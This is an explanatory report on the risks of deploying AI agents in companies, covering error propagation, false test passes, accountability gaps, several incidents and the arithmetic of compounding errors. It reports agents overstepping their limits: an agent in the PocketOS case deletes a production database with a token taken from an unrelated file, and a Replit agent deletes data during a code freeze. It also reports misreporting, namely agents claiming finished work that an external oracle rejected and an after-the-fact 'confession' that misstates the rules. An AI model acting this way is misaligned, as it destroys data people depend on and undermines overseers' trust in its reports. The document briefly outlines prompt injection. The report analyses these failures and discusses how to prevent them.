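# Risks of deploying generative AI agents in enterprises: error propagation, accountability gaps and over-reliance on automated test results

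## What is an AI agent, and what does a company rely on when it deploys one?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions through software tools. A language model on its own only produces text, but once a company connects it to tools, that text can become a database query, an edit to a file, a customer refund or a command on a live server. Coding agents, which write and change software, moved from research into everyday use during 2025. Their work has left a large public record, much larger than that of agents that handle claims, purchases or customer questions. Most of what researchers know about agents' failures therefore comes from coding agents, and some of it may not apply to other office work.

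The provider is the company that supplies the model or the agent product, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own work. If a bank lets an OpenAI agent change its payment software, the bank is the deployer and OpenAI is the provider. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is both, since it uses Claude to write its own code.

### The agent loop

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, describes how an agent works as a loop. Software around the model, called the harness, sends the model a description of the task and a list of available tools. The harness searches the model's text response for a request to use a tool and, if it finds one, runs the tool, in some set-ups only with the user's permission. It then adds the response and the tool's result to the record of the exchange and sends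 the record back to the model, which chooses the next action. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as complete. Developers also commonly set a maximum number of rounds, according to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024.

A step is one action and its result. The record grows with every step, often to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). A wrong assumption from the third step is normally still in the model's input at the thirtieth.

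Anthropic's guide contrasts agents with workflows, in which ordinary code fixes the path in advance and the model only fills in the pieces. A developer can list the steps of a workflow and put a check after each. In an agent, the model chooses the path, which makes it useful for open-ended problems but also means that nobody can list in advance every point that needs a check. The guide warns of "the potential for compounding errors" and calls it crucial that the agent get "ground truth" from its environment at each step, such as the output of a command. This works well when a mistake produces an error message, because the model can then try something else, but a command can also do the wrong thing without producing an error.

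Two companies may supervise the same product very differently, depending on how they set it up. A developer can approve every action by hand, or set the harness to accept any tool the model requests while they do other work. Robbes and colleagues associate automatic approval with very trusting users, but also with careful ones who confine the agent to an isolated environment and have extensive tests.

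Agents used outside software development follow the same loop. A customer-support agent looks up an order, reads the returns policy and issues a refund, using a tool for each step. But code is normally compiled and tested before it reaches anybody, and a refund has no equivalent checks.

### One change, from request to release

An employee at an imaginary online shop, whose servers run on London time, asks a coding agent to keep discount codes valid until midnight on their last day. The agent searches the code, finds the function that compares the expiry date with the clock, and edits it. The request doesn't specify a time zone, and the edit uses London's, so a customer in Vancouver will now lose her discount at four in the afternoon.

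The company also relies on the test suite, a set of programs that run the software and compare its behaviour with what the test writers expect. The test oracle is whatever decides whether an observed behaviour is correct. Often it is a statement of the right answer, for instance that a code works at 23:59 and fails at 00:01. A coding agent typically keeps editing until the tests pass, and the developer may have asked it to write the tests too. At the shop, the agent writes a test that again uses London time, and the test passes. This confirms that the software does what the agent took the request to mean, but anyone who relies on the result is trusting that the shop meant the same thing.

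A company also trusts that the tests ran at all, and that they ran on this version of the change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a technical review of how to evaluate and operate such systems, treats a failure to do so as separate from a poor oracle. An agent's own announcement that it has finished is weaker evidence still. Jarmak reports on 1,750 runs covering 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted work in all of its trials, but an external oracle accepted only 44% of it.

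The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed code change that others review before anyone merges it into the shared code, and usually writes the accompanying message. Some companies now add an automated reviewer, a language model that reads the change and comments on possible faults. Anthropic runs one on all proposed code changes, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. At the shop, the reviewer reads an edit, a test and a message that are consistent with one another, and suggests a clearer variable name. The next person assumes that the reviewer had the information it needed to find the fault, and that it would have commented if there were one.

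Jarmak opens with a reviewer looking at a compact diff, the list of changed lines, after the tests have passed. The record may not show whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. A large company's code is too big for the agent or the reviewer to read in full, so reviewers can judge only from the evidence somebody has arranged to record. According to Anthropic's guide, tests help to verify that code functions, while human review "remains crucial" for ensuring that a solution fits the wider requirements of the system. Whose midnight the shop meant is a question of this kind, and the reviewer has only a few changed lines and a list of passed tests from which to notice it.

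After approval, the change goes live. The release software can check that an approval exists, but not how carefully anyone read the change. In some companies, the release does not depend on approval. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, after which a rejected change can still go ahead, from an effective gate, in which a rejection triggers a mechanism that stops the release.

### Three problems that follow

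The shop's mistake entered at the first edit and passed through every later stage, because each stage worked on the output of the one before. This is error propagation, in which later steps or agents build on an earlier mistake. Within a single agent's loop, errors can spread through the growing record. When several agents divide the work, errors can also spread at the hand-off, where one agent's output becomes another's input. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on how agents perform and fail, found that failures compound nonlinearly as tasks get longer, and that agents that do well on the parts of a task do not reliably succeed on the whole.

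The passing test at the shop was a false pass, which occurs when a test or an automated review accepts wrong work. Companies can get a similar result when they test the agents themselves. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations evaluate AI products before deployment, 61% said that at least one agent or language-model feature had passed internal testing in the previous twelve months and then caused a failure that customers saw. A single case was enough to count, so the figure does not measure how often false passes occur, and the sample was small, at 140 people in all. Still, false passes are unlikely to be rare if most of these respondents reported one. Whether a person then catches them depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to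 rely on an automated result, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself.

Suppose the Vancouver customers complain. The employee who made the request never looked at the code, and the approver saw passing tests. The engineers who maintain the test suite did not write this test, and the provider did not know about the discount codes. An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and nobody can fairly and effectively make any person or body answer for it. An approval can easily create such a gap when it relies on earlier checks that themselves rely on the agent's reading of one sentence. There may also be little record of the agent's role. Coding agents often list themselves as co-authors of a change, but Robbes and colleagues note that users can switch those marks off.

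All of this can happen without anyone intending harm. Deliberate attacks on agents are a separate risk. The best known is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The software developer Simon Willison distinguishes the two risks, warning that agents can make poor decisions or fall victim to such attacks, and that either can lead to harmful tool calls. Albayaydh and colleagues instead group failures under attack with failures under unclear instructions. The distinction matters to a deployer because an attacker looks for weak points and tries again, whereas nobody caused the misreading at the shop on purpose. Narrow permissions limit the damage in both cases, but a better test for expiry dates would not stop a planted instruction.

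### How common deployment is in 2026

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, defines agents as systems that autonomously plan and execute multiple steps in a workflow. How common they are depends heavily on what one counts. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their employer was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. About two in ten respondents reported scaling coding agents (31% at the larger organisations). Fewer reported scaling agents within any single function, with 12% doing so in IT and 10% in software engineering. These figures are the impressions of 1,719 people who answered an online survey in May and June, weighted by national GDP, and they do not show how much an agent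 may do without human approval.

The number is smaller under a stricter definition. Deloitte, another consultancy, surveyed 501 senior business leaders in the United States between April and June. Only 15% had reached scaled deployments in which several agents work together, while 42% were still testing small numbers of agents. These figures are second-hand, from News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026).

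Official statistics are more reliable but cover all AI use, not just agents. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) put adoption among US firms at about 18% in April, based on a Census Bureau survey with about 117,000 responses and a response rate of around 10%. Most of the firms counted are small. Weighting firms by employment raised the share from 18% to 32% in the paper's winter data, and among very large firms in information, professional services and finance it was 50% to 60%. Comparisons with earlier years need care because the Census Bureau reworded its question in November 2025, from AI in "producing goods or services" to AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

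Coding agents leave traces in public code, such as configuration files and co-author marks. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for these traces in February and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted a coding agent. In April, the group repeated the search on projects created after late August 2025. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports adoption of 72% to 76% in these projects, compared with 26% to 33% in the older ones. Many of the new projects are themselves about AI agents, which surely raises the figure, while hidden traces lower it. Neither sample represents private company code. Evidence from inside companies is scarcer, though *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of what happens to agents' code after merging, cites a pilot at the software company Atlassian that applied an agent to over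 600 real work items in a month, with people in the loop.

The AI laboratories report the highest shares of AI-written code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In April, Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75%, with human developers reviewing the code afterwards (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*). Both companies sell AI coding tools, and nobody outside has checked the counts. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since called the 75% figure "meaningless" because, he said, AI now influences every part of the code his engineers touch (Hindustan Times, *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*). He has a point, since a line that an engineer accepted from an autocomplete tool and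 a line from an unattended agent can both count as AI-generated.

The risks from false passes and missing accountability depend most on how often changes go live without human review, and evidence on this is limited. In the VentureBeat survey, 27% of the 140 respondents said their organisation already lets some low-risk agents deploy changes without human validation, another 20% were building towards it within a year, and 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future. Among organisations that run autonomous agents, the share allowing such changes or building towards them fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Both rounds surveyed volunteers from the site's readers and panel members, and the August round included more people with the final say on AI purchases. Plumb notes that the share also fell among those with the final say, from 88% to 61%, so the change in who answered is unlikely to explain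 all of the drop.

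## What has gone wrong when companies let agents act?

Companies rarely disclose the damage their agents cause. Most publicly known incidents either visibly disrupted customers or were described by an insider, and the damage was usually sudden, such as a deleted database or a website that stopped working. An error like the shop's expiry date, which costs a few customers a discount, is seldom reported.

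In an early case, in July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit destroyed the database of the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody should change the software. Danilchenko's *AI Agent Guardrails That Work* counts this among four "production wipes" in ten months, where "production" means the live system that customers use. Of the cases since then, the deletion at the software company PocketOS is the best documented, because both PocketOS and its cloud company published an account.

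### PocketOS: nine seconds in April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the widely used coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. The company's founder described what followed in a post on X about 30 hours later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

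The agent ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with login details. Instead of reporting it, the agent tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud company Railway. This required a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent sent a single delete command. Railway's system checked that the token was valid and ran the command without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the production database and its backups, which were both stored on the volume.

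The agent first went wrong when it decided to fix a login problem by deleting storage. The command then passed the only check it met, which tested whether the sender had a valid token, not whether anyone wanted the deletion.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with most of this, including the command and the token. It adds that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, whereas a deletion through the API, the interface for other software, took effect immediately. Crane wrote that every Railway token carries full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, down to a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway did not make it obvious which one to pick. Both have a point, because a token limited to staging would presumably have prevented the loss, but apart from permissions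 for third-party apps, Abdelwahab lists no token that covers only domains, which is all PocketOS needed.

The missing delay was a hazard for people too. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume, which held production data, and asked on the support forum whether Railway could restore it. In that thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such a command deletes immediately and permanently, and pointed to the API documentation. Yet Crane says that Railway's chief executive responded to the PocketOS deletion by saying, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible."

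On the Saturday, the rental firms had no record of people who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The newer data was still missing at the end of his post, but on 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered it. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says the data was restored "apparently in full". Crane did not say in the announcement how much had been recovered, so the claim of a complete recovery rests mainly on Railway's account.

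Accounts based only on the first post therefore exaggerate the loss. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and according to Abdelwahab, the delete command made the customer's backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. PocketOS could not have known this at the time. The remaining damage was a weekend of disrupted service and a great deal of manual work.

### The agent's "confession"

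When Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had checked nothing and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this reply as an admission "on the record".

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it ran the delete command. A language model answers a question about its earlier actions as it answers any other, by generating text that fits the record in front of it. Here the record would have contained the rules, the delete command and a request for an explanation. An apologetic list of broken rules fits that record well, whatever process inside the model produced the command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to take the self-reported details "with a grain of salt".

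The agent's reply is also inaccurate about the rules. The rule it quotes forbids destructive git commands, which act on the stored history of a program's code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent broke the rule's obvious purpose but not its wording. A reader who believed the confession would wrongly conclude that a clear prohibition had failed.

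Railway can check the command and the token against its own logs, but those logs can't confirm the guess about staging. They also can't confirm Abdelwahab's remark that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", because Railway received only the request. Tom's Hardware had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so Crane is the only source for what happened on the agent's side.

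### A set-up mistake that the agent carried forward

An agent can also do great damage by building on a person's error. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a small mistake in setting up a new laptop, the automation could not tell the live system from material that was safe to delete. A clean-up meant to remove duplicates instead deleted the site's network, its services and a database with years of course data.

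Claude Code has settings that make the agent ask for permission before it acts. Grigorev had let it make and execute the changes from start to finish. He later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and so removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. He got the data back with help from support staff at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The project was one engineer's, not a large company's, but his account is easier to trust than most because he had no obvious reason to blame himself falsely.

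PocketOS and Grigorev each recovered their data only because a cloud company could restore what they could not. Neither seems to have known beforehand that this was possible.

### Kiro and the 13-hour interruption

Amazon has been involved in two disputes of this kind. The first concerns AWS Cost Explorer, which cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the tool was interrupted for 13 hours in December, after engineers let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to the newspaper, in wording repeated by Reuters, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The report relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. One of them, quoted by PC Gamer, claimed that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called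 the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. A role, the set of permissions AWS grants to a person or program, had the wrong settings. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It added that the event affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. The Financial Times had also reported a second AWS outage linked to AI tools, which Amazon called "entirely false".

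The two sides' accounts of the December event conflict less than their wording suggests. In its statement, Amazon did not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. A badly configured role would explain how the agent could do this, but not why it chose to delete a live environment to fix a problem. Amazon later introduced mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests that no second person had to approve the change in December. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, so outsiders cannot see what the engineers told the agent to do, what it did first or how they restored the service.

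### Old advice and the retail outages

The second dispute began in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week. During one, on 5 March, customers could not check out, open their account details or see prices for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes what Amazon and the press each reported about the causes.

Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's systems then let the mistake have a wider effect than they should have. An agent without access to production can evidently still contribute to an outage if someone with access follows its advice.

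Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI". That is hard to reconcile with its own description, in which the first step was bad advice from an AI tool. Amazon seems to mean that an engineer's error, whatever its source, should never have spread so far. That may well be the right lesson for its engineers, but the tool's advice was still part of the chain of events.

The Financial Times saw two versions of a document that Amazon prepared for its weekly operations meeting. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. Amazon may have found the claim embarrassing, or someone may have checked it and found it wrong. Roytburg also cites CNBC's report of a note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, who acknowledged that "best practices and safeguards"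 for generative AI were not yet fully established.

Amazon's count of one incident and the deleted phrase could both be true, because the count covers a single week and the phrase referred to several months. The Financial Times also reported, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, that Amazon then introduced a rule requiring senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing the rule and says the newspaper has corrected some of its first claims.

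Amazon has not identified which of the incidents involved the wiki. It attributed the six-hour outage to a "software code deployment", according to a news report that appears in Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents*. Headlines that blame the crash of the whole site on an old wiki page make a connection that Amazon has not made.

### The lost season of *The Challenge Sverige*

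The most recent case is from October 2026, when the Swedish channel TV4 postponed the new season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season, though it is not clear that an agent was involved. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, Aftonbladet put the loss at several hundred days of work.

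TV4's explanation changed as the story spread, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. A spokesman first blamed a technical failure, and the channel said it knew nothing of an AI agent. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said this was not a case of an AI agent "acting independently" and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. At about 3 p.m., TV4 announced that its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff responsible, not AI.

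Lindqvist's wording allows for the possibility that an agent carried out a badly worded instruction, and Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* noted that she had not ruled AI out. TV4 later ruled it out, but Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* points out that the channel has kept the details of its investigation private. Nobody has reported what task the agent had, if there was one. Until somebody does, the case is better evidence about backups than about agents. The raw footage survived, so the team can edit the season again from the beginning.

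### What the disputes are about

| Case | First wrong step | Check that passed or was missing | Damage and recovery | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Agent tries to fix a login problem by deleting storage | Token was valid; no confirmation or delay | Bookings missing over a weekend; Railway recovered the data | How narrow a token PocketOS could have chosen |
| Grigorev, reported March 2026 | Engineer's set-up mistake on a new laptop | No approval before the agent executed changes | Live site and database deleted; restored with AWS's help | Nothing major |
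| Kiro, December 2025 | Agent deletes a live environment, according to unnamed sources | Role with the wrong permissions; apparently no second reviewer | Cost tool down for a reported 13 hours; no public details of the repair | Whether to blame the agent or the user |
| Amazon retail, March 2026 | AI tool draws advice from an outdated wiki | Engineer followed the advice | One of several outages, which Amazon has not identified | How many incidents involved AI |
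| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | Unknown | Backup failed | Finished edit lost; new edit from raw footage | Whether an agent was involved at all |

Everyone who assigns blame in these cases has something at stake. Crane had customers in difficulty and had contacted lawyers, Railway was defending its product, and Amazon makes both the agent and the cloud service that went down. Whether they call the cause "user error" or "AI error" is partly a matter of wording. If the Financial Times's sources are right about Kiro, either narrower permissions or a different choice by the agent would have prevented the interruption. In that case the broad permissions and the agent's choice were both causes, and no further investigation could show that only one of them was.

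Whether agents are more dangerous than people with the same access is a factual question. Abdelwahab argues that they are different in kind, because a person who types a delete command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift, and it may not distinguish staging from production. The deletions at PocketOS and at Grigorev's site fit this description. But the Railway customer of 13 April also picked the wrong volume, and Amazon is right that people misuse broad permissions too. A handful of cases can show that a failure is possible and how it unfolds, but not whether agents fail more often than the people they replace.

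### Why the cases do not give a failure rate

A failure rate cannot be calculated from public reports, because they give neither the total number of failures nor the number of attempts. Only failures that become public can be counted, which leaves out a company that loses a day's work, restores a backup and tells nobody. The PocketOS case became known because the company's founder wrote a long post and invited reporters to contact him. Grigorev published his own mistake. Amazon said the Kiro interruption brought no customer enquiries, and the incident would probably have stayed unknown if four people had not spoken to a newspaper. The television story came out because a premiere was moved.

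Near misses are reported even less often. David Loker, a vice-president at the code-review company CodeRabbit, told Nolan about AI-generated code that looked valid but rested on wrong assumptions about the company's own system. He said it might have passed a quick review and would have taken down the production database. This case is more like the shop's discount code than any of the deletions are, and it is public only because a reporter happened to interview him. Providers sometimes disclose cases that outsiders might never have traced to an agent. The Insider mentions an Anthropic report on unintended actions by Claude in other organisations' systems, including a false tip to the police in a murder case.

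Catalogues of such cases have the same gaps as the reports they collect. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, files press reports under each incident. Its entry on PocketOS includes Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), which has "backups zapped" in its headline. The outlet's later article on the recovery describes the damage very differently, so how severe a catalogued incident seems can depend on which day's report a reader opens.

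*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a larger collection from the security company Cyera, advertises 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells products for controlling AI agents, so it benefits from an alarming number. The cases may still be real, but any such total depends on decisions about what to include. A compiler could count *The Challenge Sverige* based on Aftonbladet's sources or leave it out based on TV4's denial. Amazon's week of outages could count as four cases, as one, or as none if bad advice isn't an agent's action.

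Retelling adds further errors. Legal Insurrection reproduces a social media post that merges Amazon's two disputes into one, claiming that Kiro deleted a production environment and caused a six-hour outage with 6.3 million lost orders. The deletion belongs to the December interruption of a cost tool, and the six hours belong to the shopping site's outage in March. News reports also repeat old cases when they cover new ones. Tom's Hardware and Digital Trends both accompanied the Swedish story with earlier deletions of a database and of a user's hard drive, and TechRadar recalled a developer whose agent had removed nearly 50,000 files in 103 seconds. This repetition may easily lead readers to overestimate the number of incidents.

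Cyera's 188 cases cannot be converted into a failure rate, because nobody has published a count of the tasks that agents performed. If the cases are complete and correct and came from a million tasks, about one task in 5,300 caused damage. If they came from a billion, the rate was one in 5.3 million. If only a tenth of such incidents become public, both rates should be ten times higher.

Providers could count the tasks their agents complete, but the runs that Jarmak reports showed that completed tasks can still be wrong. To estimate the failure rate, a company would have to record every task it gives an agent and have someone independently check a random sample, including tasks that appeared to go well. To compare agents with people, it would have to do the same for employees with the same permissions.

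## How do errors add up over a long chain of actions?

Public reports do not give a failure rate for agents, but arithmetic shows how a small failure rate per step adds up over a long task. Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of earlier steps, and one wrong step spoils the whole task. The chance of completing the task correctly is then p^n. With p = 0.95 and n = 20, this is 36%, so an agent that gets 95% of steps right will fail nearly two thirds of such tasks.

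| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

To complete 99% of its 20-step tasks, an agent could afford only one error in about 2,000 steps.

The formula applies only where later steps depend on earlier ones, as when an agent moves a database to a new server. An agent that handles 1,000 separate refunds with 95% accuracy gets about 950 right, because a mistake in one refund does not affect the next.

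### What repair changes

Agents and the people around them also correct mistakes. If they fix a fraction r of the errors before a later step builds on them, the failure rate per step drops from 1 - p to (1 - p)(1 - r). With r = 0.8, a failure rate of 5% becomes 1%, and a 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time instead of 36%, even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

A command that fails with an error message is easy to catch, but the mistake over the shop's London time zone produced no message. Suppose that four fifths of an agent's errors produce a message, and that the agent fixes all of these and none of the others. That also gives r = 0.8, but the 18% of tasks that still fail would all look like successes.

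The formula also assumes that repairs do no harm, but at PocketOS the agent deleted the production volume while trying to fix a login problem. Albayaydh and colleagues found that scaffolding, the extra software around a model meant to help it plan or check its work, does not consistently improve reliability.

Coding agents have an advantage here because compilers and test suites report many errors quickly. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a Berkeley-led study of deployed agents, found that most other agents get no such feedback. A company that uses an agent on insurance cases may learn of a mistake only from a later financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's treatment. The same model could therefore have a high r in software and a low r in claims handling.

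Steps also differ in difficulty. If 19 steps each succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds only 60% of the time, the whole task succeeds about half the time. Perfecting the 19 easy steps would raise this to 60%, while perfecting the hard one would raise it to 83%. A company that knows only the average success rate per step cannot tell which step most needs a check.

### LeCun's argument and the replies

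The same arithmetic underlies a well-known argument against language models in general. For a debate at New York University in March 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun prepared a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. The argument is that if every token has a small, independent chance of making the answer wrong, and the model cannot recover from the error, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with its length.

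Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use similar assumptions as an illustration but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They calculate that a model with a success rate of p per step can take ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its overall chance of success drops to s. For s = 0.5, a success rate of 99% per step gives 69 steps, and 99.9% gives 693. That improvement would look negligible on a test of single steps. The formula therefore sets a fixed limit on task length only if p stops improving.

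LeCun's argument also assumes that errors are final, but agents can often correct them, for example by reading an error message and rewriting the code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and "ability to adapt to mistakes", together with better reasoning and use of tools.

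These replies seem enough to rebut the claim that language models can never manage long tasks. They are weaker for errors that nobody notices, because r is then zero and the chance of a correct result still falls exponentially with the number of steps.

### Models that see their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether p stays constant during a task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between -99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect at the first turn, yet even the best performer, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

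Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, even though the researchers scored only the latest addition and did not penalise a model again for a total that was already wrong. Either the growing length of the record or the mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were still almost perfect at that point when the record had no errors. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors, even in larger models.

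The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and that a record full of wrong sums is likely to be followed by another wrong sum. They also report the effect in more realistic tests, including a simulated online shop. Removing earlier turns from the record reduced the effect, but telling the models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

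Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. The Qwen3 thinking models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Thinking also helped models do many additions in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4, the runner-up, managed 432. If each addition had the same, independent chance of error, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 additions.

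A thinking agent in a company can still be misled by its own early errors in a way that this scoring doesn't capture. The shop's agent wrote a test in London time because its edit already used London time. The test followed correctly from a wrong premise, so Sinha and colleagues would count that step as a success, but the customer in Vancouver still loses her discount.

The experiment used models available in 2025, and the evidence for newer ones is less direct. *TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, examined around 10,000 runs by seven models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi-K2.5, and sorted the failures by type. These included poor plans, wrong judgements of the outcome and failures of monitoring, and some patterns recurred across model families. This suggests that newer agents still have trouble keeping track of their own work. But classifying finished runs, unlike planting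 errors in the record, cannot show that an early error caused a later one.

### A half-life measured in human time

Steps are hard to count in real work, because one agent may do with a single command what another does with five. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, a method described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gives an agent software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and runs it six times on each. After reviewers check for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring, METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not the time the agent takes, since the agent is typically several times faster than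 a person.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a simple model fits these results roughly as well as METR's curve. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Statisticians call this a constant-hazard model, where the hazard is the risk of failing at a given moment after succeeding so far. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(-t/T), the same formula as for radioactive decay with half-life T. This is equivalent to p^n with minutes in place of steps, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

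The 50% horizon, T, determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times T. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of T, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would therefore reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of about seven minutes or less.

METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come fairly close to this. Its 50% horizon of 59 minutes predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR reported 15, a difference that Ord considers within the noise. The prediction is much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5. In December 2025, METR reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for this model on the older of its two task suites. The predicted 80% horizon is about 93 minutes, but METR reported 27. Both values in this comparison have to come from the same suite, because METR (2026) later re-estimated 14 of its 33 models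 on a larger one and the horizons changed somewhat.

METR estimates both the 50% and 80% horizons from one fitted curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. Unlike Ord's curve, this one can become flatter or steeper to fit the data. A few failures on short tasks, or successes on very long ones, will flatten it and lower the 80% horizon.

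The choice of curve matters more the further the success rate is from 50%. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the two published values for Opus 4.5, gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, while the constant-hazard model gives about four minutes. METR publishes no 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

### Does the risk rise or fall during a task?

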